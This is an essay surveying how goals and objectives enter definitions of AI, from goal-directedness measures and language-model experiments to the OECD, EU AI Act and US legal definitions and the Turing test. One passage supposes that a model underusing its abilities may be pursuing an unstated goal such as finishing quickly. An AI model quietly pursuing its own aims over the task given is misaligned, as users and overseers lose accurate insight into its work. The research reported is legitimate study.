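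The first five steps are sound for any fixed behaviour without randomness. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah rejected the sixth, and used the construction against a common argument about advanced AI. That argument starts from the claim, set out in AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, that whatever you care about, you do best to give it consistent numerical values and maximise the expected sum. Some people inferred that a highly intelligent machine must maximise a utility function, and so must pursue goals. Shah replied that a robot that merely twitches also maximises some utility function. The inference needs a separate reason to think that the machine cares about outcomes. AI Impacts therefore defends a weaker claim, that coherence pushes machines towards goals.

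Another response to Shah, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, concedes that every object perfectly maximises the function that gives 1 to whatever the object actually causes, but adds that modelling the object that way may still be a bad idea. When it is a good idea, the object's behaviour will seem goal-directed, at least to the person doing the modelling, so this account relies on an observer, as Dennett's does.

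By Shah's test, it makes sense to say a machine has a goal if the goal predicts its behaviour in new situations. Suppose one noughts-and-crosses program searches for winning moves, and another looks up the same moves in a table. They play identically until someone changes the rules so that three in a row loses. Given the new rules, the search program finds good moves again, while the table program keeps making rows of three. The goal of winning therefore predicts only the search program's behaviour under the new rules.

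A machine could be said to have a goal only if that goal is simple and predicts the machine's behaviour in new situations. A reward function made up to fit whatever the machine does fails this test, because nobody can write it down without already knowing what the machine does in every situation. "Keep the room at 20 degrees" passes, because it is short and correctly predicts that a working thermostat will turn on the heating when the room is at 3 degrees.

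The broken thermostat still passes this test, because "stay off" is even shorter and predicts its behaviour at every temperature. To exclude it, one has to add that a goal must be an outcome of the machine's actions, not the actions themselves.

### Scoring a mouse

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) builds on these ideas with a numerical measure of how well a supposed goal predicts what a system does, an approach that follows Dennett. Its example is a mouse that can turn left or right, with cheese on one side.

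An observer first supposes a utility function, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The observer then works out how a mouse with that goal would behave at each level of skill, assuming as little else about it as possible. Here the mouse turns towards the cheese with probability e^β / (e^β + e^−β), where β is its skill. When β is 0 the mouse turns at random, and as β grows the probability approaches 1. Finally, the observer picks the β that best predicts the real mouse's behaviour and calculates how much better this prediction is than a coin toss.

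For a mouse that turns towards the cheese with probability *p*, the score at one junction comes to

ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

A mouse that is right half the time scores 0. One that is right 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that is always right scores ln 2, or 0.69.

Suppose there are three such junctions, each scored separately. A mouse that is right at all three scores 3 ln 2 ≈ 2.08. That exact series of turns has a probability of 1 under the cheese hypothesis and 1/8 under a coin toss, and the score is the natural logarithm of the ratio between them, which is 8. A mouse that is right 75% of the time (β ≈ 0.55) scores 0.13 at each junction and about 0.39 in all, so the goal helps only a little in predicting its turns.

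A mouse that always turns away from the cheese also scores 2.08. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because such consistent failure is unlikely to be an accident, though they mention that one could make the mouse's score negative. The maximum score also rises with the number of decisions, so a long maze can provide more evidence than a short one.

Researchers tested a measure of goal-directedness in a small simulated world where an agent must reach a goal square without falling off a cliff. The score fell towards 0 as they made the agent's moves more random. It also fell when they enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four, even though the agent still behaved optimally. Many policies would reach an easy goal anyway, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it.

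To escape the triviality argument, MacDermott and colleagues let the observer score a system only against outcomes other than its own actions. Without this restriction, every non-random policy gets the maximum score. They conclude that scoring a language model against the text it produces would reveal little. To find out whether a next-word predictor has a goal, the observer must name some effect beyond the text, such as whether readers change their minds, and check whether assuming the model aims at that effect predicts its words.

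The restriction doesn't fully solve the problem of the broken thermostat. In a cold house, leaving the heating off makes the room colder, so the goal "the colder the better" predicts every signal the broken thermostat sends. It therefore scores as well as a working thermostat when measured against the room's temperature. One remedy that MacDermott and colleagues suggest for false goals in general is to intervene on the system and check whether the goal still predicts its behaviour. If the broken thermostat is connected to an air conditioner, it leaves the air conditioner off and the room gets warm, so cold was not its goal. But the working thermostat fails the same test, because it cools the room it is supposed to keep warm. Either the test is too strict or thermostats have no goals of their own.

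### No cheese, a stone and a black hole

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that any such measure can be objective, and they make their case with variations on the mouse.

In one case, the maze contains no cheese. No route is better than another, so a mouse searching hard for cheese looks the same as one wandering about. In another, a stone replaces the mouse. The stone can't move, so its only possible behaviour is also its best. In a third, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it turns, so a mouse that wants to reach the black hole can't fail.

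MacDermott and colleagues had already proved that a system scores 0 for any outcome it can't affect, which seems to cover all three counterexamples. Rajcic and Søgaard answer that when 0 is the highest possible score, every behaviour is equally directed at the cheese, and that whether the mouse "affects" its fate in the black hole depends on how one sets up the model. For the stone, 0 is surely the right answer. The empty maze is a better counterexample, because a mouse can look for cheese that isn't there, just as people look for keys that someone has stolen. The score is defensible only as a measure of evidence, which is how MacDermott and colleagues say to read it. A low score then means that this maze provides no evidence about the mouse, and the obvious next step is to test the mouse in a maze with cheese.

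A more serious problem is how specifically to describe the goal. The mouse might be after this piece of cheese, any cheese, any protein, or just relief from hunger, and it might or might not still run if it could eat the cheese only tomorrow. All of these possibilities fit the same path through the maze. More experiments, such as offering cream cheese, can distinguish between some of them, but there is always a finer description that the experiments so far have not ruled out.

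A machine's beliefs make its goal harder to identify. A drone that sets a pizza down on a motorway may have a bad goal, or a good goal and a bad map. *Math for AI safety* reports that behaviour alone can't determine both the goal and the beliefs without further assumptions, because many combinations of the two fit the same behaviour. The same is true of people. With a second mouse in the maze, each animal's best move may depend on what it expects the other to do, and the calculations soon become too large to carry out.

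Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that "goal-directedness cannot claim to be an objective measure". It indicates only how well a formal model fits a system. They would rather watch how goal-directed behaviour arises in simulations with many agents than look for goals inside a single agent, though they don't think measuring is misguided.

They also report an experiment against the idea that goals can be read from a machine's internals. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is weak evidence, since a classifier may miss something that is there, and researchers who look inside language models usually examine the activity that a particular input produces, not the raw weights.

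### Testing language models

A machine can fail at a task because it isn't directed at the goal or because it isn't able to reach it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, set out to separate these. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as

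(actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of capabilities − random performance).

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random choices give 15 cm on average. The model could reach 17 cm if it fully used its abilities, but it reaches 16 cm, so its score is (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5. A less capable model can still score 1 by doing the best it can.

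The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, all since overtaken. The models worked in a simulated world of three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall, with 30 runs of each task. They could measure a block as often as they liked, but each reading had a random error of about 10%. One task was to build the tallest two-block tower. Another was to divide blocks of known height between two towers so that the lower one was as tall as possible. A third also required building those towers, with a 20% chance that a random action would replace the chosen one and a 20% chance that a Wikipedia passage would interrupt. The last combined all three. To estimate each model's capability, the researchers tested it on the parts separately, such as finding the height of a single block, and then simulated how well it would do on the whole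 task if it performed each part equally well there.

Most models fell short of a full score. They all took fewer measurements when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, noted that it should probably measure again, then built a poor tower without doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their abilities fully. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but it still didn't use its abilities fully.

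Everitt and colleagues also found that the models' ranking by goal-directedness stayed roughly the same across tasks and differed from their ranking by performance. GPT-4o, for example, was excellent at building towers when that was all it had to do, but no better than the others when it also had to plan them. The researchers found that long conversations mostly did not explain the shortfall. These results suggest that the score measures a fairly stable property of a model, at least in tasks with blocks, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that goal-directedness is only an observer's interpretation.

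However, the score measures only how fully a model serves the goal given in its prompt, and can't detect any other goals the model may have. The researchers point out that developers may have trained these models to keep answers short and finish promptly. A model that measured each block once might have been failing at the tower task, or it might have been successfully pursuing a different goal, such as finishing quickly.

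### Reading a map and a plan

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested a model's behaviour and examined its internal representations. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to move one step at a time to a goal square on grids of up to 15 by 15 squares. The model did worse on larger grids and on those with more walls, but equally well when they rotated or mirrored a grid, so it wasn't just following a habit such as going right.

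The researchers then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, the key was useless, yet the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. They suspect that the model had learned from games that keys mean progress. An observer who saw only these runs might say that the model had a second, weaker goal of collecting keys, or that it had one goal and was easily distracted. The behaviour alone doesn't show which description is correct.

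Arghal and colleagues trained a small network, called a probe, to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The probe identified about 70% of the squares correctly and, on average, placed the goal within two squares of its true position. An average of 57.9% of the model's wrong moves would have been right on the reconstructed grid. Many of these mistakes therefore look like sensible attempts to reach the goal with a faulty map, like the pizza drone's. But the reconstruction was crude, and overall the model's moves fitted the real grid slightly better than the reconstructed one.

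Another probe was used to test for plans. It predicted the model's next move correctly 66% of the time from activity just before the model acted, compared with 25% for guessing. It predicted all of the next five moves correctly 7.3% of the time from activity before the model began to reason, compared with about 0.1% for guessing.

A language model can hold something like a map and a short plan, which is more than a thermostat has. But finding the goal square's location with a probe doesn't show that the model uses it as a goal. The square was in the prompt, and a model asked only to describe the grid would presumably encode it too. To show that the internal state steers the behaviour, researchers have to change the state and see the behaviour change. Arghal and colleagues tried this by swapping in activity from a grid where the goal, or the model itself, was somewhere else. The swap affected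 the model's moves only when they made it in every layer of the network at once, and only at certain points in the text. They regard the causal link as an open question.

### Whether it matters that goals depend on the observer

If Rajcic and Søgaard are right, whether a machine has a goal depends partly on the observer's choices. A definition that mentions a machine's goals can still be usable if it states these choices. Speed also depends on a choice, since a train passenger can be at rest relative to the seat and moving at 200 kilometres an hour relative to the track. People agree about speeds because they agree what to measure them against. Similarly, two people who choose the same outcome, maze and comparison with chance will both give the 75% mouse a score of 0.39. Nearly all existing definitions leave these choices out.

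Several authors now treat having a goal as a matter of degree. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria, describes a scale for purpose that Chiappetta and Mahari derived partly from American case law on intent. At level 0, a system has no representation of a goal and only reacts. At level 1, it can restate a goal, but people can easily redirect it. At level 2, it keeps to the goal within a single context or for a short time. A thermostat belongs at level 0 unless its dial counts as a representation. A next-word predictor might reach level 1, since it can restate a goal in its text and a new sentence is enough to redirect it.

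A scale still needs a cut-off if the definition has to give a yes-or-no answer. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, sets a fairly high one for agents. The system must pursue objectives by planning and acting in several steps, and must adapt its goals to its environment instead of optimising a fixed target. The objectives may come from outside or from the system itself. This excludes the thermostat and any language model that only reacts to the immediate context. The cut-off is reasonable for agents, but as a definition of AI it would exclude a great deal, including most image recognition.

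Definitions that equate intelligence with achieving one's own goals face a worse problem. If an observer infers a machine's goals from what it tends to bring about, the machine will nearly always turn out to be good at achieving them. The triviality argument is the extreme case of this problem, and the mouse measure has a milder version of it. A mouse that wants cheese but has learned every turn the wrong way round makes the same turns as a mouse that skilfully avoids cheese, so they get the same score even though only the first is incompetent.

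An observer needs an independent way of knowing what a machine was supposed to achieve before calling it incompetent. Everitt and colleagues take the goal from the prompt, and Legg and Hutter's formula uses the evaluator's rewards. In principle, the goal could also come from inside the machine, if researchers could show that a stored goal was steering it, but the experiments on GPT-OSS-20B have not yet shown this even for a goal square on a grid. For now, a person has to supply the goal for a definition that rates machines by their success.

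## Objectives in legal definitions of AI

A legal definition of AI only has to establish which products the law applies to, not how successful they are, yet most such definitions mention objectives. One way to test whether the word matters is to delete it and see whether the law would then cover different machines.

### From "human-defined" to "explicit or implicit"

In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments "for a given set of human-defined objectives". In November 2023 it replaced that phrase with "for explicit or implicit objectives". It also added content, such as text and images, to the list of outputs, and required that the system infer from its input how to generate outputs.

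The OECD said it wanted the definition to stay technically accurate as technology developed, and mentioned generative AI in particular. The term "human-defined" fits a language model badly if its engineers don't know which objectives its training data contain. *Lineage Entries*, by Custis, Walker and colleagues, gives another example. The AI company Anthropic has used AI models to supervise the training of other models under principles that people wrote, and a principle is at least one step removed from an objective.

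The OECD experts deny that dropping "human-defined" implies that machines have goals of their own. They hold that the setting of objectives "can always be traced back to a human" who started the development, though they add that some systems develop sub-objectives or set objectives for other systems. On their account, that person need not have stated every objective.

The United States has kept the older phrase, "human-defined objectives", in its legal definition of AI. The definition, which is the same in the U.S. Code (2022) and the U.S. Code (2024), adds that AI systems perceive environments, turn those perceptions into models through automated analysis, and use the models to formulate options. The legal scholar Nathan Walker, in his entry for Custis and colleagues, objects that developers increasingly design AI agents to set their own aims, and suggests "direct or indirect human-defined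 objectives" instead.

In a handbook for lawmakers published by the policy group Aspen Digital, Garcia and Tursman find that many proposed federal bills borrow either this definition or an older one from a 2018 defence act, or both. The 2018 definition lists five kinds of system and mentions achieving goals only in the last. Drafters often copy such wording without noticing the assumptions behind it in its original setting.

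In March 2024 the OECD (2024) published a memorandum explaining its revision. It sorts objectives into four categories, which can overlap:

- *Explicit and human-defined.* The developer writes the objective into the system, as in a game-playing program or a simple classifier.
- *Implicit in rules.* A driving system may have the rule "If the traffic light is red, stop." Nothing in the system mentions avoiding accidents, though its designer had that in mind.
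- *Implicit in training data.* A language model learns to imitate human writing, along with whatever objectives the writing contains.
- *Not fully known in advance.* A system learns what people want by interacting with them, like a recommender that gradually narrows down a model of each user's preferences.

Under the second category in the OECD's account, the kitchen robot whose only rule is about a kettle has an objective, which its engineer left unstated.

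The fourth category in the OECD's definition covers objectives that the machine doesn't yet fully know. It therefore already includes a machine that starts out not knowing whether its user prefers tea or juice and tries to find out, which is the main example for people who want to define AI by the satisfaction of preferences. The objective in this case is the user's, whereas in the first category it is one that a developer gave the machine. A recommender that maximises clicks and one that tries to learn what its users want both work "for objectives", so the clause no longer specifies whose objectives it means.

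### Objectives and purposes in the AI Act

Article 3(1) of the EU's AI Act closely follows the OECD's 2023 definition. The European Commission breaks the Act's definition into seven elements: an AI system runs on a machine, has some degree of autonomy, may adapt after deployment, works "for explicit or implicit objectives", infers from its input how to generate outputs, produces outputs such as predictions or decisions, and can influence a physical or virtual environment through them. Because of the word "may", a system that never adapts can still qualify.

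The Commission's July 2025 guidelines describe explicit objectives as goals that a developer encodes directly, for example as a cost function to minimise. Implicit objectives "may be deduced from the behaviour or underlying assumptions of the system". The guidelines give no method for this deduction, so they leave open the choices involved in inferring a goal from behaviour.

The Commission illustrates its distinction between objectives and intended purpose with a company's virtual assistant. The assistant's objective might be to answer questions about a set of documents accurately, while its intended purpose is to help a certain department do its work. Achieving that purpose also depends on factors beyond the assistant, such as the quality of the documents and how the assistant fits into the department's routine.

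Inspectors can find the intended purpose far more easily than an implicit objective, because the Act locates it in the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documentation (text in Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The Act also defines a system's "performance" as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, so it measures success against the provider's goal rather than the machine's. If the click recommender's provider sells it as a way to keep people well informed, and it fails to do that, then in law it performs badly however many clicks it collects.

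EU lawmakers amended the AI Act in 2026 but did not change Article 3(1). The amendments, called the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). The final text from the Council of the EU (2026) changes the Act's list of definitions only by revising "safety component" and adding two entries for sizes of company.

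### What keeps linear regression out

The objectives clause can't be the reason linear regression is excluded, because total squared error is the kind of cost function that the Commission gives as an example of an explicit objective. Nor can it be the reason for excluding an even simpler system on the Commission's list, which forecasts tomorrow's temperature as the average of last week's. The average is the single number with the smallest total squared error, so this forecaster minimises a cost function too. For example, if the temperatures on three days were 14, 16 and 21 degrees, the average would be 17, with a total squared error of 9 + 1 + 16 = 26. A guess of 16 or 18 would give 29.

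The European Commission places its exclusions under the definition's fifth element, inference, which it calls the indispensable condition that distinguishes AI from other systems. Recital 12, an explanatory passage in the Act, says the definition should not cover systems that run only on rules written by people. This rules out a thermostat but not regression, which fits its line to data. The Commission concedes that regression models have "the capacity to infer", but holds that they do not go beyond "basic data processing", and treats their many years of established use as a sign of this.

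Inference alone doesn't exclude regression. The Commission's guidelines exclude it by a further standard, that such systems have a "limited capacity to analyse patterns and adjust autonomously their output". This is a poor standard. The guidelines say elsewhere that a system needn't adapt at all after deployment. They also contrast the excluded systems with ones that adjust their decision-making models "in an intelligent way", which is circular in a definition of artificial intelligence. And if long use is evidence against being AI, today's image classifiers will eventually stop meeting the definition.

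The Commission's exclusion of a chess program conflicts with its own list of techniques that enable inference. That list includes searching and "search and optimisation methods", and the program searches through moves. The Commission excludes the program because it applies predefined rules and doesn't learn from data, yet it includes expert systems, which reason from rules that people have encoded.

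The Commission also excludes any system "whose performance can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule". Read literally, this would exempt an expensive neural network from the law if its forecasts were no better than last week's average, though the Commission may not have intended that.

The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. Courts have begun to send it questions. Inside Global Tech's *CJEU Receives Questions on the AI Act Relating to Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes a Bulgarian case in which a telecoms company sued a customer over unpaid bills, and the customer argued that the automatic calculation of his fees fell under the Act's rules on automated decisions. In another Bulgarian case, reported on EU Law Radar, a court asks how to classify software that helped an expert witness write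 a report. The billing program has an obvious objective, which is to calculate the correct fee, but the objectives clause doesn't help decide whether the program is AI.

Linklaters' *EU*, a law firm's commentary, acknowledges that the guidelines leave a large grey area but suggests that this may not matter much in practice, because the Act's heavy obligations fall on a few uses and the technology they need will often clearly be AI. That seems right for face recognition. It is less convincing for credit scoring, which the Act lists as a high-risk use. Lenders have long scored credit with logistic regression, a close relative of linear regression that estimates probabilities, and a bank would want to know whether such a model counts as AI.

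### The same clause with a different list

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act allows a rough comparison with the later text, because it combined an objectives clause with a different way of excluding systems, a list of techniques. It is often described as defining AI by the list alone. *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021) reproduces the proposal's definition of an AI system as software that is developed with one or more of the listed techniques and can generate outputs "for a given set of human-defined objectives". A recital in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2021)206* counts the objectives among the software's key functional characteristics and treats the list as a complement.

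The list, an annex titled *Artificial Intelligence Techniques and Approaches*, had three entries: machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based approaches, and "Statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, search and optimization methods". The third entry covers both regression and the chess program.

| Machine | Its objective | 2021 proposal | Current Act, on the Commission's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
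| Thermostat | Hold the set temperature | Not AI | Not AI |
| Linear regression | Smallest squared error | AI | Not AI, though critics dispute the reading |
| Chess program | Reach the best position | AI | Not AI |
| Next-word predictor | Implicit in the training data | AI | AI |
| Click recommender | Most clicks | AI | AI |

Every machine in the table has an objective by the Commission's standards. Two of them were classified differently under the two drafts, but not because of the objectives clause. The new clause is broader than the old one, so if it had any effect, it would have brought more machines under the definition.

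To exclude traditional software, the Council of the EU (2021) added a requirement of "learning, reasoning or modelling" to its compromise text. This requirement concerns how a system reaches its objectives, and the Council left the objectives unchanged. Negotiators seem to have understood that AI differs from traditional software in its methods rather than in having objectives.

A technique list is easy to apply, since an engineer knows whether a product uses machine learning. But it goes out of date, and the Commission planned to keep amending it. The 2026 amendments bring back a list of technologies, but only to specify which kinds of system each independent testing body may assess. In the version from the Council of the EU, one entry covers AI systems "based on search and optimisation", which fits poorly with the Commission's treatment of the chess program. This new list only classifies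 systems that already count as AI, so it doesn't replace the definition.

### Deleting the clause

The 2023 revision removed the one limiting word in the phrase when it replaced "human-defined" with "explicit or implicit". "Human-defined" could exclude a system that pursued objectives no person had defined. "Explicit or implicit" excludes nothing, because every objective is one or the other. The word "objectives" could still exclude a machine, but only if nobody could deduce any objective from its behaviour, and even a thermostat stuck on "off" does not clearly meet that condition.

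A defender of the clause could say that the word "implicit" keeps systems from escaping the definition. Without it, the maker of a chatbot might argue in court that the law doesn't apply because nobody gave the product any objective. This is a fair point against the 2019 wording, but deleting the whole clause would also remove the maker's argument, which depends on the definition mentioning objectives.

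A better defence of including objectives is that "infers how to generate outputs" makes little sense unless the outputs serve some purpose. Recital 12 explains machine learning as learning from data "how to achieve certain objectives", and logic-based approaches as working from a representation of "the task to be solved". If Article 3(1) left out objectives, the explanation of inference would still rely on them. But the same recital also describes inference as a capability to derive "models or algorithms, or both, from inputs or data", without mentioning an objective. Lawmakers could rely on that description alone, but the definition would then exclude some systems built from rules that experts wrote by hand, and lawmakers would still have to explain why a fitted line isn't a model derived from data.

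Some organisations have drafted definitions that do not mention objectives. CAIDP Europe, an advocacy group, proposed one that covers any machine-based system whose outputs "may mimic human behaviour" and can influence an environment. Because it also leaves out inference, this definition is broad enough to include a thermostat. A thermostat's signal to the heating is an output that influences a physical environment, and the word "may" means that the output does not have to mimic human behaviour. UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural and scientific agency, also names no objectives in its definition, which Custis and colleagues quote. It requires "a capacity to learn and to perform cognitive tasks" and so relies on the word "cognitive", which is no clearer than "objective".

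The Canadian government's rules for public services define an automated decision system as any technology that "assists or replaces the judgment of human decision makers", and they explicitly include regression. The definition covers a regression that helps an official decide who gets a benefit, but not a chess program. It works well because its boundary depends on what people use the system for, which an inspector can usually establish. It leaves out the machine's goals but still depends on the goals of the office that uses it. Garcia and Tursman report that some drafters could go further and not define AI at all. For example, a law against discrimination in hiring can apply whether an employer uses a neural network, a spreadsheet or personal judgment.

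### Thresholds of computing power

Other laws classify models by the amount of computation used to train them. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and its developer then has extra duties. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 sets its threshold at 10²⁶. Developers can estimate the number from their hardware and training time, without considering the model's objectives, and two people's estimates should roughly agree.

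The number is exact, but it measures computation, which has no particular connection with intelligence. A supercomputer that performs 10¹⁸ operations a second would reach the European figure of 10²⁵ in about 116 days, even if it spent them simulating the weather and trained nothing. The classical chess program involves no training, so its score is zero. A threshold can pick out the largest AI models only after some other definition has established that they are AI models.

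The EU's AI Act and California's law both include objectives in their definitions. The AI Act does so indirectly, by requiring a general-purpose model to be capable of "competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", since competence needs a standard that somebody has set. California's law defines an AI model as a system that can, "for explicit or implicit objectives", infer how to generate outputs. That phrase comes from the OECD's definition, to which the law adds a training-compute threshold.

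## Defining intelligence by likeness to humans, learning or prediction

Deleting "objectives" from a statute changes little, and it leaves open what intelligence is, if not the ability to achieve goals. Researchers have instead proposed likeness to human beings, adaptation, quick learning and accurate prediction. None of these seems to require a machine to have goals of its own, but somebody must still decide what to test and which results are good, and that decision can reintroduce goals.

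### The imitation game

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, without seeing either, and tries to tell which is which. If the judge can't, the machine counts as thinking. Wang points out that Turing meant passing only as a sufficient condition for thinking, although much of the public treats the test as the definition of AI. A machine that fails might still be thinking, but in a way very unlike a person's.

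The Turing test does not depend on the machine's goals. A pretrained next-word predictor could take part by continuing a transcript in which one speaker is human, and it would pass or fail on its words alone. The judge does apply a standard, but it is an odd one because it rewards likeness to humans rather than quality. For example, a machine that instantly multiplied two nine-digit numbers would reveal that it was not human.

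Language models passed the Turing test in a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen. Ma and Narayanan (2026), who cite the experiment in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, take it to show only that the statistical patterns in a vast amount of text are enough to predict language very well, and they require much more of an intelligent system. They could hardly respond that way if "intelligent" meant able to pass the test.

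The thermostat, the regression, the chess program and the recommender can't hold a conversation, so they fail the test. This doesn't show that they lack intelligence, because passing the test is only a sufficient condition for it.

Turing's test compares a machine with a person only by their inputs and outputs. Wang notes that a stricter standard could require their internal states to match too, which would turn AI into brain simulation. He rejects both as definitions because they are too closely tied to human beings. An intelligent extraterrestrial, for example, would fail Turing's test. Similarly, an engineer could aim to build a machine that flies or one that flies like a bird, but someone who confused the two aims would reject many good aircraft.

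### A standard that moves

Other definitions require a machine to do what people do, but not to be mistaken for a person. In 1968 Marvin Minsky, one of AI's founders, described the field's aim as getting machines to do what "would require intelligence if done by men". Rapaport, who quotes this, thinks Minsky could have avoided tying AI to humans by dropping the last four words. Without them, however, the definition would be circular.

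Minsky's definition classifies most of the test cases correctly. A person needs intelligence to play chess, continue a general's speech or choose a film for a stranger, but very little to light a stove whenever the thermometer drops below 20 degrees. However, fitting a line to data by hand and doing long division both take some training, so linear regression and a pocket calculator also qualify.

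Somebody has to choose the tasks, and that choice can reintroduce goals. Wang quotes an "employment test" that the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed in 2005, which measures progress by the fraction of ordinary human jobs that machines can do acceptably. Employers judge what is acceptable by what they want done, so the test depends on their goals even though it doesn't refer to the machine's.

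If AI is instead defined as getting computers to solve problems that only the human mind can solve, a program that solves one isn't AI, because the problem is no longer one that only the human mind can solve. Wang quotes the resulting joke that "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". Rapaport cites a serious version from the computer scientist Bertram Raphael, who described AI as a collective name for problems that nobody yet knows how to solve properly by computer. Under such a definition, nothing would count as AI once a machine could do everything people can do.

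Minsky's wording avoids this problem because chess still requires intelligence when a person plays it, whatever machines can do. But people's opinion of the task tends to change, as it did after Deep Blue beat Kasparov. One remedy is to count only tasks that no machine could do in a fixed year, such as 1950. Chess and translation would then stay on the list permanently, and two people could agree on most of its contents. The year would be arbitrary, but many legal boundaries are also arbitrary and still useful.

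Wang's deeper objection is that a list of solved problems leaves out how the machine solved them. Most people don't consider it intelligent to try every possibility, even when that works perfectly. They associate intelligence with flexibility, which a list of tasks doesn't measure.

### Adapting with too little

Wang's own definition of intelligence, adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources, is about flexibility. A system has insufficient knowledge when it doesn't already have a procedure that solves the problem perfectly, and insufficient resources when it doesn't have the time such a procedure would take.

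This places three conditions on the system. It must be *finite*, with roughly constant speed and memory that it has to manage. It must work in *real time*, handling new tasks that can arrive at any moment and for which a late answer may be worthless. And it must be *open*, with no restriction on the content of what it may have to learn or do. A doctor in an emergency ward meets all three conditions. Patients arrive without warning, some have illnesses she has never seen, and she can't order every test.

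Wang uses "adapt" to mean an attempt to adjust, whether or not it succeeds. The adjustment only has to make sense given past experience. A shopkeeper who orders umbrellas after a week of rain has adapted, even if the next month is sunny and the umbrellas don't sell. Wang's definition is unusual in not requiring success, which is normally where an evaluator's goals enter a definition.

Defining intelligence as adaptation still involves goals, because a change counts as an adaptation only if it serves some purpose. Iron rusts in response to its surroundings, but rusting is not adaptation. Wang explains adaptation in terms of tasks and demands, and of getting the best result that the available knowledge and resources allow. His reasoning program, NARS, stores goals and desires alongside its beliefs, and its tasks can come from users or from its own reasoning. The word "task" therefore brings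 the machine's goals, the user's goals or both into the definition.

The definition is also very strict. A thermostat has a constant ability, which Wang considers the opposite of intelligence. Linear regression applies a fixed procedure to data it has in full. The chess program runs short of time, but it accepts only one kind of task and learns nothing from its games. The next-word predictor changed a great deal during training, but its numbers are now fixed. It can pick up a pattern from the text it is given, but it keeps nothing afterwards. Wang says that deep learning, the method behind such models, has trouble learning in real time from data that arrive piece by piece. The recommender comes closest if it updates itself after every click, but it can't take on a new kind of task.

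Wang accepts this result. He holds that traditional computer systems have no intelligence, however useful they are, and that the several research fields called AI share the name for historical reasons. This position is defensible for a scientist deciding what to build, but a regulator who adopted it would have almost nothing to regulate.

Rapaport mainly criticizes the contrast Wang draws between intelligence and computation. A computer can only run algorithms, so if intelligence is different from computation, it is hard to see what an artificially intelligent computer would be doing. Wang already answers this in the paper. Every step NARS takes follows an algorithm, but NARS combines the steps afresh for each problem. Because its memory has changed, it may handle the same problem differently the next time. NARS therefore has no fixed algorithm for that type of problem, and one can only record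 what it did on each occasion.

Rapaport replies that nobody claimed a single algorithm must do everything. He adds that AI researchers have used heuristics from the beginning. He defines a heuristic for a hard problem as an algorithm for another problem whose solution is "good enough" for the hard one. He seems right that nothing in NARS goes beyond computation. Wang can concede this and still distinguish programs that have a fixed way of solving a problem from programs that don't. Rapaport's account also depends on someone's standard, since he admits that "good enough" is subjective.

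### Goals that come late

Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, think that Legg and Hutter's definition starts too late because it takes for granted an agent, an environment, a boundary between them and a goal. A newborn baby has no clear idea of where it ends and the world begins, and it learns to talk although nothing it says is clear at first. Weinbaum and Veitas hold that general intelligence begins with forming problems, well before anyone solves one. They call this process open-ended intelligence and describe it as the "sense-making" through which agents, objects and goals gradually take shape.

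One of their arguments is that no goal could be general enough for a fully general intelligence, because choosing a goal means favouring some outcomes over others. A "universal goal" that included every possible goal would be absurd, because pursuing some of them would reduce an agent's chances of achieving the rest.

This argument works against a definition that gives the agent one fixed goal. It works less well against Legg and Hutter's formula, which tests the agent in one environment at a time, each with its own rewards, and never combines the goals. Weinbaum and Veitas make a stronger objection when they say that someone has fixed those rewards in advance. An agent that invented a new and worthwhile aim would not score higher on the formula unless the aim happened to earn reward.

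Their alternative is hard to apply. The makers of all five test machines decided in advance what the machine takes in, what it puts out and, in most cases, what it optimises, so presumably none of the machines shows open-ended intelligence. But two people who disagreed about a more complex machine would have no procedure for settling the disagreement. Weinbaum and Veitas concede that their concept "can never be spoken of clearly". It is more useful as a reminder that goals develop over time than as a definition, and it still refers to goals, which it treats as products of intelligence.

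### Learning from little experience

The AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). His full formula uses the theory of Kolmogorov complexity, but a simplified version is

intelligence = average over tasks of (skill × difficulty) / (priors + experience).

*Skill* is how well the system performs a task. *Difficulty* is how far the task goes beyond anything the system practised. *Priors* are the relevant knowledge built into the system at the start, and *experience* is the information it receives while learning.

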